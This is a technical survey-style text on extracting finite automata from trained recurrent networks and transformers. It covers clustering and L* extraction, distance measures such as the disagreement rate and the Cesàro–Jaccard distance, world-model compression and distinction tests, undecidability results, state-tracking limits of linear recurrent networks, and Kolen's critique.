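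The table shows how many networks had a perfect clustering. Here n is the number of states in the minimal DFA or, for the context-free languages, the corresponding size of the reference, which is larger when the labels include the stack. Logistic regression, which is fitted using the labels, is included for comparison.

| Method | Regular languages (1,350) | Context-free: location (600) | Location and stack height (600) | Location and top symbol (600) |
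|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, n clusters | 49 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| k-means, 6n clusters | 629 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| k-means, 8n clusters | 783 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Mean shift, finest setting | 1,331 | 260 | 81 | 66 |
| Logistic regression | 1,235 | 43 | 30 | 35 |

When k-means uses exactly as many clusters as the oracle has states, it almost never finds those states. With eight times as many clusters, or 32 for a four-state oracle, it finds a perfect clustering for 58% of the networks trained on regular languages.

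A single misplaced vector among about 10,000 is enough to prevent a perfect score. The average weighted ambiguity with 8n clusters was only 0.018 for regular languages, so many of the networks without a perfect score came close, but the worst had an ambiguity of 0.67. Someone who extracts an automaton from a single network without knowing the oracle cannot tell from these averages whether that network's ambiguity is high.

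Mean shift looks better only because its finest setting barely groups the vectors. It was the only clustering method to pass a statistical test of whether at least 95% of networks have a weighted ambiguity below 0.05.

For context-free languages, k-means found perfect clusterings for at most 16 of the 600 networks, which Muškardin and colleagues give as 2.6%. The average weighted ambiguity with 8n clusters was between 0.23 and 0.25, whichever label they used. One likely reason is that a network can track nesting depth by gradually increasing or decreasing a number, which leaves no gaps for a clustering method to find.

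The correlation between accuracy and ambiguity across networks also differs by language class. For regular languages it was −0.80, meaning that more accurate networks generally had cleaner clusters, so low ambiguity is a reasonable sign of good learning. For context-free languages it was −0.01, so high ambiguity is not a sign of bad learning.

### Disagreement rate

The *disagreement rate* between two recognizers is the share of strings that one accepts and the other rejects. This distance is based on their answers, so it requires no clusters or coordinates. Because there are infinitely many strings, the rate depends on how likely each one is to be drawn.

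Two wrong machines for the even-even language show how much this matters:

- The *length machine* accepts every string of even length. It has two states.
- The *mod-4 machine* accepts a string when the number of a's is a multiple of four, and ignores the b's. It has four states, like the oracle.

On long random strings, with even and odd lengths equally common, the length machine's disagreement rate is 1/4. It correctly rejects every odd-length string and accepts every even-length one. Half of the even-length strings have an even number of both symbols, so accepting them is correct. The other half have an odd number of both and should be rejected.

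The mod-4 machine makes different mistakes. When the length is even, it wrongly rejects the roughly one quarter of strings whose number of a's leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. When the length is odd, it wrongly accepts the roughly one quarter whose number of a's is a multiple of 4. Its disagreement rate is therefore also about 1/4.

The tie disappears if the test set has equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, which is common. The length machine never rejects a string in the language, but it accepts a third of those outside it, so its rate is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/6. The mod-4 machine rejects half the strings in the language and accepts a sixth of those outside it, so its rate is ½ × 1/2 + ½ × 1/6 = 1/3.

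| Test strings | Length machine | Mod-4 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Random, even and odd lengths equally common | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Random, even lengths only | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Random, odd lengths only | 0 | 1/4 |
| Half accepted, half rejected by the oracle | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Either machine can look better depending on the test strings, and the length machine can even look perfect. It helps to report separately the share r of strings in the language that a machine rejects and the share s of strings outside the language that it accepts. If a fraction p of the test strings is in the language, the disagreement rate is pr + (1 − p)s, so readers can calculate it for any p. Researchers still have to state the mix of string lengths, because r and s also depend on it.

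For two DFAs, the rate at any given length can be computed exactly. Run both machines together and treat each pair of states as one state. Let A be the matrix that counts how many symbols lead from each pair to each other pair. Let i be a row vector that marks the starting pair, and let f be a column vector that marks the pairs in which exactly one machine accepts. With two symbols, the disagreement rate at length n is

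i Aⁿ f / 2ⁿ

For a network and a DFA, no such matrix is available, so researchers try every string up to some length or draw a sample.

### Removing the choice of length

The distance between two languages at a given length may not approach a limit as the length grows. *Regular Language Distance and Entropy* (Parker, Yancey and Yancey, 2016) gives the example of `a*` and `(aa)*`. These languages contain the same strings at even lengths and share none at odd lengths, so their distance alternates between 0 and 1.

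Parker, Yancey and Yancey start from the Jaccard distance, which divides the number of strings in exactly one of two sets by the number in at least one. For two languages K and L, let Jₙ(K, L) be this distance for strings of length up to n. These values can also alternate forever, so they average them:

J(K, L) = lim (1/n) (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ)

They use the two DFAs to prove that this limit, the Cesàro–Jaccard distance, exists for every pair of regular languages. The length machine's distance from the even-even language is 0.5. For the mod-4 machine, Jₙ approaches 0.6 for even n and 0.75 for odd n, so the distance is their average, 0.675.

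The Jaccard distance ignores strings that both machines reject, which is useful for languages with few strings. A machine that rejects everything differs from `(ab)*` on only one of the 1,024 strings of length ten, but its Jaccard distance from that language is 1.

It also has disadvantages. With two symbols, about half of all strings up to length n have length exactly n, so the limit depends only on behavior at great lengths. A network could misclassify every string of up to 50 symbols without changing the limit. Parker and colleagues also found that a similar distance, the plain limit of Jₙ, is 0 or 1 for most pairs of languages over more than one symbol, because one of the two counts usually grows exponentially faster than the other.

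They suggest adding growth rates instead. Let h(L) be the rate at which the number of strings in L grows with length, measured in bits per symbol. The *entropy sum* distance between two languages K and L is h of the strings only in K plus h of the strings only in L. It is 1 for the length machine, which makes mistakes in one direction, and 2 for the mod-4 machine, which makes them in both.

None of these distances accounts for how similar strings are to one another, as *Asymptotic Hausdorff and Language Similarity* (2026) points out about the Cesàro–Jaccard distance. Wrongly accepting a string one symbol away from the language counts as much as wrongly accepting one that looks nothing like it.

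### Compression and distinction

The two wrong machines disagree with the oracle at the same rate on random strings but have different faults. The length machine merges oracle states, since it treats ε and ab alike. The mod-4 machine both splits and merges oracle states, since it treats ε and aa differently but ε and b alike.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose separate tests for these faults. They designed the tests for models that predict the next symbol and tried them on transformers, but the tests use only the model's predictions, so they also work for recurrent networks.

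Checking single predictions is not enough to show that a model tracks the state of a game. Suppose players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that always gives all seven columns the same probability does not track the board at all, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states because a column is rarely full. Single predictions can also fail to distinguish two different boards, which may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ.

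The tests therefore use longer continuations, as the Myhill–Nerode theorem does. A model *allows* a continuation after a prefix if it gives each symbol in turn a probability above a threshold θ. For two oracle states q₁ and q₂, the *boundary* is the set of shortest continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂. "Shortest" means that every shorter beginning of the continuation is valid from both. The model has a boundary of its own for any two prefixes u₁ and u₂, which consists of the shortest continuations that it allows after u₁ but not after u₂. If u₁ leads to q₁ and u₂ leads to q₂, the two boundaries can be compared:

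- *Recall* is the share of the oracle's boundary that the model allows after u₁ but not after u₂.
- *Precision* is the share of the model's boundary that is valid from q₁ but not from q₂.

In the *distinction* test, the two prefixes lead to different oracle states, and the model receives precision and recall scores. In the *compression* test, they lead to the same state, so the oracle has no boundary and recall is undefined. Precision is then 1 if the model also has no boundary and 0 if it has one.

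The tests can be applied to the two wrong machines if an end marker is added to the alphabet and each machine allows the marker exactly when it accepts the prefix. The length machine passes every compression test, because prefixes in the same oracle state always have lengths of the same parity. In the distinction test, it has a recall of 1 for four of the six pairs of oracle states and 0 for the other two (EE with OO, and OE with EO). The mod-4 machine fails about half the compression tests on long random prefixes. The tests therefore show a difference between the two machines, even though both have a disagreement rate of 1/4.

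### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. One model learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths with noisy street lengths, and one from random walks. The true street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and together with the destination it defines a DFA. They set the threshold θ to 0.01.

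| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded correctly | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent in the first two columns, although the legal-turn scores are rounded up to 100%. The model trained on random walks also distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but fails half the compression tests.

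The low scores went with fragile behavior. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, the model trained on shortest paths completed only 8% of its routes validly. The model trained on random walks still completed all of its routes, and 74% of them when they replaced three quarters of the turns. A map they drew from this model's routes had streets running in impossible directions. They concluded that the models were far from recovering the street map.

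### What a failed compression test means

*World Modeling in Transformers*, published in September 2026, reaches a different conclusion about the model trained on random walks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found a vector for each intersection inside the model. With these vectors, they could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they replaced the current intersection's vector with that of another, the model usually chose a next turn that was correct for the new one. This worked in more than half the cases for 94% of the intersections they could test.

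They then examined 146 pairs of prefixes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, both prefixes decoded to the correct shared intersection at their end. In the failed pairs, the model's representation of its position became wrong later, during the continuation.

To check this, Beckmann and colleagues kept the prefixes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, while both prefixes still decoded correctly in 99.8% of cases. Across seven distances, the score fell as illegal turns rose, with a correlation of −0.96. When they strengthened the vector for the correct position after each turn, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

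Longer continuations are more likely to reveal a difference in how the model treats two prefixes. Suppose that each symbol has a 1% chance of being allowed after one prefix but not the other. A continuation of 50 symbols then reveals a difference about 40% of the time. A compression score is therefore hard to interpret without the lengths of the continuations, just as a disagreement rate is hard to interpret without the distribution of strings.

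The failures that Vafa and colleagues found remain under this explanation. The model behaves differently after two prefixes that the oracle treats alike, so it is not equivalent to the street map's DFA. The new evidence changes the diagnosis from a wrong map to errors in using a mostly correct one, but only for the model trained on random walks. For the model trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could decode just 13% of the intersections to the same standard.

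A recurrent network always passes the compression test on two prefixes that give it exactly the same hidden state. A transformer can still access the original symbols, so it is less certain to pass when two prefixes end in similar vectors.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to raise the scores by training transformers on the shortest-path routes to predict several turns ahead instead of one. Predicting four turns raised compression precision from 0.108 to 0.119, an increase about the size of the reported spread, and lowered distinction precision from 0.357 to 0.298. The best version of their method, which also trains the model to predict its own later hidden states, reached a compression precision of 0.143. It also raised the average cosine similarity between hidden states for equivalent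 prefixes from 0.69 to 0.85. Hidden states can therefore become much more alike while the model's behavior changes only a little.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer so that its current hidden state and the next symbol are enough to predict its next hidden state. They prove that if this training succeeds completely, the hidden state holds everything from the past that the model needs to predict the future. Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.556 for such a model and 0.523 for an ordinary one of the same size.

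The threshold θ is another weakness of the tests. A symbol with a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other counts as a difference, although the model treats the two almost alike. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids thresholds by looking only at the move the model would make. An opponent plays legal chess moves chosen to lead the model into an illegal one, and a single illegal move proves that the model has not learned the rules. All 24 models failed. Against one model trained on ten million random games, an opponent that moved at random caused an illegal move in 67% of games, and one that chose the move most likely to cause an illegal reply did so in 97%.

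Their method can only find moves that a model should not make. A model that always picked the same legal move in a given position would pass, even if it had learned nothing about which other moves were legal. It would fail the distinction test, which also checks whether the model allows the continuations it should.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes another approach that does not depend on a threshold. The method is to repeatedly fit a trained model to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed set of states, and then observe how the model extends each dataset to new inputs. With an oracle, the labels in each dataset would depend only on the oracle's state, so a model that had learned those states should tend to give equivalent prefixes the same label.

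### What no algorithm can compute

All distances based on a network's answers rely on samples or on strings of limited length. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that, for networks that assign a weight to each string, an exact distance over all strings is impossible to compute in general. The paper compares ReLU networks with probabilistic automata, which choose transitions and stop at random and so give each string a probability.

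Their proof uses the halting problem. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine (a general model of a computer) and every input, whether the machine ever stops. The proof turns that question into a question about distance:

1. Take an automaton with one state and one symbol, a. At each step it either reads another a or stops, each with probability 1/2. The string of n a's then has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.
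2. Choose any Turing machine and input. Build a ReLU network that simulates the machine, one step at a time, in its hidden numbers. This is possible because the numbers have unlimited precision.
3. Give the network a unit that stays at 0 while the machine runs and becomes 1 when it halts.
4. Connect this unit to the output so that the network gives a and the end of the string equal probabilities as long as the unit is 0, and different ones after it becomes 1.
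5. The network now agrees with the automaton on every string if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether they agree would solve the halting problem.

An algorithm that computed any distance between these networks and automata could also decide whether they agree, because the distance is zero exactly when they do. Since this is undecidable, no such algorithm exists. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether the same is true for tanh and sigmoid networks. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent language models are equivalent, or find the smallest one equivalent to a given network.

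Several restrictions make the problem solvable, though often not quickly.

One can compare a network and an automaton on all strings of up to m symbols by trying each string. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that this problem is EXP-hard when m is written in binary, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

Suppose the probabilities the network assigns to all strings sum to one, and define distance as the largest difference between the network's and the automaton's probabilities for any string. An algorithm can decide whether this distance is greater than a chosen number c. It compares the two probabilities for each string in order until the network and the automaton have each assigned a total probability of at least 1 − c. No remaining string can have a probability above c in either, so none can produce a difference greater than c. For the one-state automaton above and c =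 0.01, the automaton reaches the required total within the first seven strings, but the network may need many more. Repeating this with smaller values of c narrows down the distance, although it can never confirm that the distance is exactly zero. With a limit on string length, the problem is NP-hard, even for networks that store each number in two bits.

Real computers store each hidden number in a fixed number of bits. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a recurrent network with D hidden numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. In principle, an algorithm can therefore decide whether the network is equivalent to an oracle. But a network with 50 hidden numbers of 32 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 482 digits.

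Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, show that simple recurrent language models are equivalent to a subclass of probabilistic finite-state automata. Comparing such a network exactly with the oracle therefore means comparing two automata.

One can also approximate the disagreement rate under a fixed distribution as closely as one likes by leaving out very long strings, which have little total probability. In practice, testing a random sample takes less computation. If a network and its oracle agree on all N strings drawn independently from the distribution, the disagreement rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Agreement on 3,000 strings therefore gives a bound of about 0.1%, which applies only to strings drawn from the same distribution.

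## Comparing network types and extraction methods against the oracle

The type of network may affect how closely its states match the oracle's, and the extraction method may affect how well researchers can see the match. Dave and colleagues trained thousands of small networks of different types, extracted automata from each one with both clustering and L*, and compared the results.

Their two research questions are about Euclidean distance: how close a network's states come to the oracle's, and which extraction method best recovers a stable network's states from a partly trained one. They measured accuracy, how much it varied between training runs, and the number of states in the extracted automata, but never computed Euclidean distance.

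### Networks, languages and training

The study covers the LSTM, the GRU, the second-order network and the multiplicative-integration network. The last approximates the second-order network by computing one vector from the input and one from the hidden state, then multiplying them entry by entry. With 25 hidden units, it has 851 parameters, compared with 2,551 for the second-order network and 3,126 for the LSTM.

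Dave and colleagues trained these networks on the seven Tomita languages and on Dyck languages with two, three, six and eight types of brackets. For the Tomita languages, they used one to five times as many hidden units as the oracle had states. The Dyck languages have no finite oracle, so the number of hidden units was instead a multiple of the number of bracket types. They trained each network from ten random starting points, or *seeds*, on strings of 2 to 50 symbols, and tested it on new strings of up to 100 symbols.

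They also trained a second set of networks on the Tomita languages and stopped each one once its validation accuracy passed 85%. None exceeded 90%.

The paper gives the total as 3,600 networks in some places and 3,200 in others. Each language has 200 networks, from four types, five sizes and ten seeds. The Tomita languages, each used twice, account for 2,800 networks. Adding four Dyck languages makes 3,600, and adding only two makes 3,200. The computing budget includes only two Dyck languages, but the results cover four, so 3,600 is more likely to be correct.

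### How accuracy varied between seeds

The network types differed most clearly on Tomita language 6, where the numbers of a's and b's must be equal modulo 3. The table shows the standard deviation of test accuracy over ten seeds for networks with six hidden units.

| Network | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Second-order | 0 |
| LSTM | 15.81 |
| GRU | 23.85 |
| Multiplicative-integration | 26.35 |

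These numbers probably reflect how many training runs failed completely. If one network in ten stays at 50% accuracy and the other nine reach 100%, the standard deviation is 15.81 points, exactly the LSTM's figure. With five such failures in ten it is 26.35, exactly matching the multiplicative-integration network, and with three it is 24.15, close to the GRU's figure.

If so, the second-order network was the only type that never failed, but ten runs are too few to establish a large advantage over the LSTM. For a network with no failures in ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The gap between zero failures and five is harder to attribute to chance.

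A low spread does not show that a network is close to the oracle. Ten networks that all learn the same wrong rule have a spread of zero, and nine failures with one success give the same spread, 15.81 points, as nine successes with one failure. On language 6, the second-order network had both a low spread and the highest average accuracy. But accuracy does not measure how close the hidden states are to the oracle's, so these results do not settle the question about Euclidean distance.

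### Clustering against L*

For each network, Dave and colleagues made five DFAs by clustering, with more clusters each time. They minimized all five and kept the one that did best on validation strings. They also extracted one DFA with L*, following the method of Weiss and colleagues.

For fully trained networks on the Tomita languages, DFAs extracted by clustering and by L* had similar accuracy, but those from L* could be far larger. The oracle for language 5, the even-even language, has four states. Clustering gave fewer than ten states for most seeds, while the largest L* DFA had more than 200 for the LSTM, the GRU and the second-order network, and about 150 for the multiplicative-integration network. The paper's abstract attributes the large L* DFAs to partly trained networks, but its main text reports them for fully trained ones.

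This difference is weaker evidence against L* than it appears, because the figures of 200 and 150 are maximums over ten seeds and a single network error can add dozens of states. The oversized machines do show that some second-order networks made errors too. Clustering hides such errors because it cannot produce more states than clusters, so its low counts are partly a result of the limit the researchers chose.

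The accuracy gap was larger for the early-stopped networks. L* failed to extract a valid DFA from LSTMs and GRUs on languages 3 and 7, and its results on languages 5 and 6 varied widely between seeds. Clustering was steadier, especially with second-order networks. On languages 3 and 7, the DFAs from LSTMs were more accurate on average than those from second-order networks, but their accuracy varied more.

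Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the better method for imperfect networks, but they measured the DFA's accuracy on the language, not its agreement with the network. A DFA that faithfully reproduces an 87%-accurate network should itself be about 87% accurate. If clustering produces a more accurate DFA, it has removed some of the network's errors, which is useful for recovering the rule but misleading as an explanation of the network.

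The selection step also favors clustering. The validation strings carry the correct labels, so clustering had five chances to match the language and L* had one. If the five candidates' accuracies were independent and normally distributed, choosing the best would raise the average by about 1.2 standard deviations and reduce the spread by a third. The real effect is probably smaller because all five candidates come from the same network. L* proposes a series of DFAs as it runs, so a fairer test would have chosen the best of those on the same validation strings.

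### Results on the Dyck languages

On the Dyck languages, LSTMs and GRUs reached almost 100% accuracy with fewer hidden units than the other two types, and GRUs did best overall. But the network that classifies strings best does not always yield the best automaton. Clustering extracted more accurate DFAs from second-order networks than from GRUs across a wider range of sizes.

The accuracy of DFAs extracted from GRUs and multiplicative-integration networks had a standard deviation of 16 to 22 points with L*, compared with 5 to 15 with clustering. For second-order networks, it was 0.5 to 3 points with either method. Many of the DFAs that L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs did worse than chance. Dave and colleagues observed that L* depended heavily on the first counterexamples it received.

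L* produced machines with around 100 states, while clustering always produced machines with fewer than 50. A DFA needs a different state for every sequence of open brackets it can track. With eight types of brackets, tracking two levels of nesting takes 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 states, plus a dead state. The machines from clustering are therefore too small to handle two levels correctly, however well they score on the test strings.

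### The theorem about n + 1 neurons

One reason to expect second-order networks to do well is a theorem by Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*. For any DFA with n states, there is a second-order network with n + 1 neurons and limited numerical precision that simulates it, one step per symbol. The construction copies the DFA's transition table into the weights:

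1. Assign one neuron to each state. When the DFA is in state j, neuron j is close to 1 and the others are close to 0.
2. Set the weight Wᵢⱼₖ to 1 if reading symbol k takes the DFA from state j to state i, and to 0 otherwise.
3. To read a symbol, compute the weighted sum for each neuron. The sum is close to 1 for the next state and close to 0 for every other state.
4. Pass each sum s through the function 1/(1 + e^(−H(s − ½))). If H is large, this function is steep and pushes the values back towards 0 and 1, so small errors do not build up.

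The remaining neuron can signal whether the network accepts the string.

For the even-even language, the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) represents the state EE. Reading a gives the sums (0, 1, 0, 0), which represent OE. If H is 10, every neuron stays within about 0.007 of 0 or 1 for strings of any length. If H is 4 or less, all the values drift towards ½ until they no longer identify the state. H must be larger when many states lead to the same one, because the small errors in their neurons' values add up.

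The construction uses five neurons for this language. For first-order networks, such as the Elman network, Mali and colleagues give the number as 2mn − m + 3 for an alphabet of m symbols, which is 17 here. Neither number is the minimum for a particular language, since the hand-made second-order network needs only two neurons.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that training will find them. Its proof takes the weights from the transition table, whereas gradient descent uses only labeled strings and can produce weights that fit those strings but fail on others. The theorem's wording allows the network to start from "an arbitrary distribution", but the proof does not cover training.

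Mali and colleagues' experiments illustrate the gap. They trained networks on Tomita strings of up to 50 symbols, and second-order networks did best with 16 hidden units, more than enough for the construction. Using clustering, they extracted a stable DFA from second-order networks in eight of ten cases, from LSTMs in six and from simple recurrent networks in five. The LSTMs were much larger, with two layers of 128 units, which may partly explain why they yielded fewer stable DFAs than the second-order networks.

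They then stopped training after five consecutive passes with perfect validation accuracy. The success rate fell to four in ten for LSTMs and three in ten for simple networks. Second-order networks still yielded DFAs, but these had far more states and did not always minimize to the oracle.

### Stability on languages that require counting

In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) compared LSTMs with second-order networks on eight Dyck and counting languages. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, using ten seeds. They also trained versions in which the recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values and only the output layer learned.

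The rejected strings were of three kinds: random strings, accepted strings with up to a quarter edited, and near misses, such as strings with one a too few and one b too many. The table shows mean accuracy and standard deviation for the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ (equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order).

| Rejected strings | LSTM, fully trained | LSTM, output layer only | Second-order, fully trained | Second-order, output layer only |
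|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.28 ± 0.29 | 93.14 ± 2.53 | 99.27 ± 0.48 | 83.32 ± 0.03 |
| Edited | 90.17 ± 15.30 | 78.60 ± 1.54 | 97.27 ± 0.35 | 69.66 ± 0.03 |
| Near misses | 74.35 ± 13.23 | 74.48 ± 0.73 | 82.10 ± 3.30 | 69.85 ± 0.07 |

When the rejected strings were random, an LSTM with an untrained recurrent layer still scored 93%, so a high score on such strings is weak evidence that a network counts. Training the recurrent layer did not raise the average score when the rejected strings were near misses, although the best fully trained LSTM reached 87%.

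The last column also shows that a low spread is weak evidence of correctness. The untrained second-order layers gave nearly identical results for every seed, but about 30% of their answers on the two harder sets were wrong.

An LSTM can count in its memory cell, but its output layer receives only the hidden state, which is a gated tanh of the cell. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to exactly 1, so the output layer can't distinguish those two counts. Dave and colleagues found that the cell of an LSTM trained on a single type of bracket changed steadily during a run of opening brackets, but the count collapsed at a closing bracket. The second-order network was more stable, but it has no mechanism for unlimited counting.

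### Which oracles a linear recurrent network can hold

Many recent language models use *linear* recurrent networks, which update their state without a squashing function:

H(t) = A(x(t)) H(t−1) + B(x(t))

The matrix A and the added term B depend on the current symbol but not on the state. This lets a computer process a whole sequence in parallel during training, but it also limits which automata the network can simulate. The limits depend on the allowed values of A.

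For the even-even language, a linear network can use the same two numbers as the hand-made network, p and q, without the tanh. It multiplies p by −1 when it reads a and q by −1 when it reads b. All prefixes in one oracle state then have the same vector, so the network has four hidden states and matches the oracle perfectly.

Many linear networks do not allow negative multipliers. If each a changes p to λp + c, with λ between 0 and 1, then repeated a's move p in only one direction, so in exact arithmetic p cannot track whether the number of a's is even. For larger matrices, the *eigenvalues* of A (the factors by which it stretches certain directions) take the place of λ. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, credits the general result to Grazzi and colleagues, who also proved that counting modulo three needs a richer kind of matrix.

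A regular language is *star-free* if recognizing it doesn't require counting modulo a number. Of the seven Tomita languages, only 1, 2, 4 and 7 are star-free. According to *Yggdrasil* (2026), Sarrof and colleagues proved in 2024 that state-space models, a family of linear recurrent networks, recognize exactly the star-free languages when they have non-negative gates and finite precision.

The limit is less strict for other designs. *Gated DeltaNet*, a linear network now common in language models, uses

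A = α(I − βkkᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1, and α is a gate between 0 and 1. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that with β between 0 and 1, which rules out negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet can recognize every star-free language and some others. One of these is `(aa)*`, for which the construction relies on rounding. Steifer shows that non-negative gates can also track parity if every bit appears twice in the input, which gives the network two updates per bit.

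If β can be as large as 2, the eigenvalues can reach −1 and Gated DeltaNet can recognize every regular language. For example, A swaps two numbers when α = 1, β = 2 and k = (1, −1)/√2. Repeated swaps can produce any ordering of a list. The oracle that tracks the order of five objects has 120 states, one per ordering.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on this task in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, writing it as Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print some of them. DeltaNet, the version without α, learned the task on all five seeds when β could reach 2. Neither DeltaNet with β limited to 1 nor a transformer learned it reliably.

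In the successful network, one of the parallel units in layer 12 kept β close to 2. Reducing β in that unit lowered accuracy, while reducing it in any other unit in the layer had no effect. The network therefore used the negative eigenvalues to track the order.

Other designs differ in which oracles they can represent. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that DeltaNet and RWKV-7, another linear network, can simulate any DFA. Networks whose matrix A is diagonal or the same for every symbol probably cannot, and *M²RNN* (2026) gives the ordering of five objects as a task they fail. Among released language models, the seven-billion-parameter model in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows negative eigenvalues, but Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not use them.

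As with the n + 1 theorem, a network that can represent an automaton will not necessarily learn it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports training on sequences of 8 to 256 variable updates and testing on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate at every length on star-free and modular addition tasks, even without negative eigenvalues. On tasks that swap variables, the version with negative eigenvalues worked only up to about ten times the training length, although the theory allows a solution for any length. The version without them failed on sequences longer than those in training.

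A linear network can also give the right answers without a visible match to the oracle's states. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) prove in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* that a state-space model can reproduce any Moore machine exactly. In their construction, the matrix A is the identity, and the matrix B subtracts the old state's vector and adds the new state's. But each input must already contain the current state as well as the symbol, so something outside the linear update must track the state.

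State-space models trained from random weights, without this construction, matched the oracle perfectly on 33.3% of tasks. L* did so on 77.3%, although it could query the oracle directly. One of the trained models produced every test output correctly, but its hidden states for different oracle states overlapped. Clusters of these hidden states matched the oracle states with an adjusted Rand index of 0.414, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

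Fishell and colleagues conclude that training did not recover the automaton's structure, but they clustered the hidden states using only the two directions of greatest variance. The oracle's states could still be separate in the remaining dimensions. A decoder trained on the full vectors would be a better test.

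## Checking whether the network behaves as a small finite machine

Every recurrent network on a real computer is a finite machine, but its number of possible states can be enormous. A network with 100 hidden units of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰ possible states. That is enough to give every string of a's and b's up to 3,199 symbols long its own state, so we learn almost nothing about how the network works from knowing that it is finite.

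The claim to test is that a few states are enough at every string length. The table shows how many states a DFA needs to correctly classify all strings up to a given length, for the even-even language and nested brackets of one or two types.

| Maximum length | Even-even | One type of bracket | Two types of bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 64 |
| 20 | 4 | 12 | 2,048 |
| 50 | 4 | 27 | 67,108,864 |

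If a network behaves as a small finite machine, the number of states it needs must stop growing early, as it does in the even-even column.

### Regions instead of points

For some networks, we can prove directly that the network behaves as a finite automaton. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a chapter on discrete-time recurrent networks, defines what this requires. Each automaton state has its own region of the hidden space, and the regions do not overlap. The network must start in the start state's region. Whenever the automaton moves from state q to state r on a symbol, the network must move from every point in q's region to some point in r's region. The network's output must also match the automaton's at every point in each region.

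The hand-made network meets this definition. The four regions are the squares where the absolute values of p and q are both between 0.9 and 1, with one square for each combination of signs. Reading a symbol turns an absolute value of 0.9 into tanh(1.8) ≈ 0.947 and an absolute value of 1 into tanh(2) ≈ 0.964, so every point lands inside the correct next square. The network accepts when p + q is above 1, and this sum is at least 1.8 in the square for EE and at most 0.1 in the others. This check covers strings of every length. In a trained network with 100 units, nobody knows in advance where such regions lie or whether they exist.

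### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), John Kolen argued that the small machines researchers extract from networks can be illusions. The states of a minimal DFA differ in which continuations they accept, but clustering groups hidden-state vectors by their current positions. It discards each vector's exact position within its cluster, which may determine what the network does many steps later.

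One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. If the range is divided into equal thirds, A, B and C, then A can lead to A or B, B to A or C, and C to B or C, even though the rule is deterministic. Smaller regions only postpone the problem, because two numbers 0.001 apart are about half the range apart after nine steps, and halving the width of the regions delays this kind of separation by only one step.

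Kolen showed the same effect in a network with three hidden units, whose output was A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started the network from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, the points fell on both sides of the output boundary for the first time, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the full range of states the network could reach. A clustering method would have put all 1,000 starting points in one state, even though they led to different outputs. Kolen added that it is very hard to tell a nondeterministic machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

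He also argued that the machine a researcher finds depends on how the researcher divides the space. For example, an observer might record at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left (l) or the right (r). The record consists of runs of r's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. Together, the records from wheels of many speeds form a context-free language that no DFA recognizes. If the observer adds a third region in the middle, the same wheels produce a context-sensitive language, which takes a more powerful machine to recognize.

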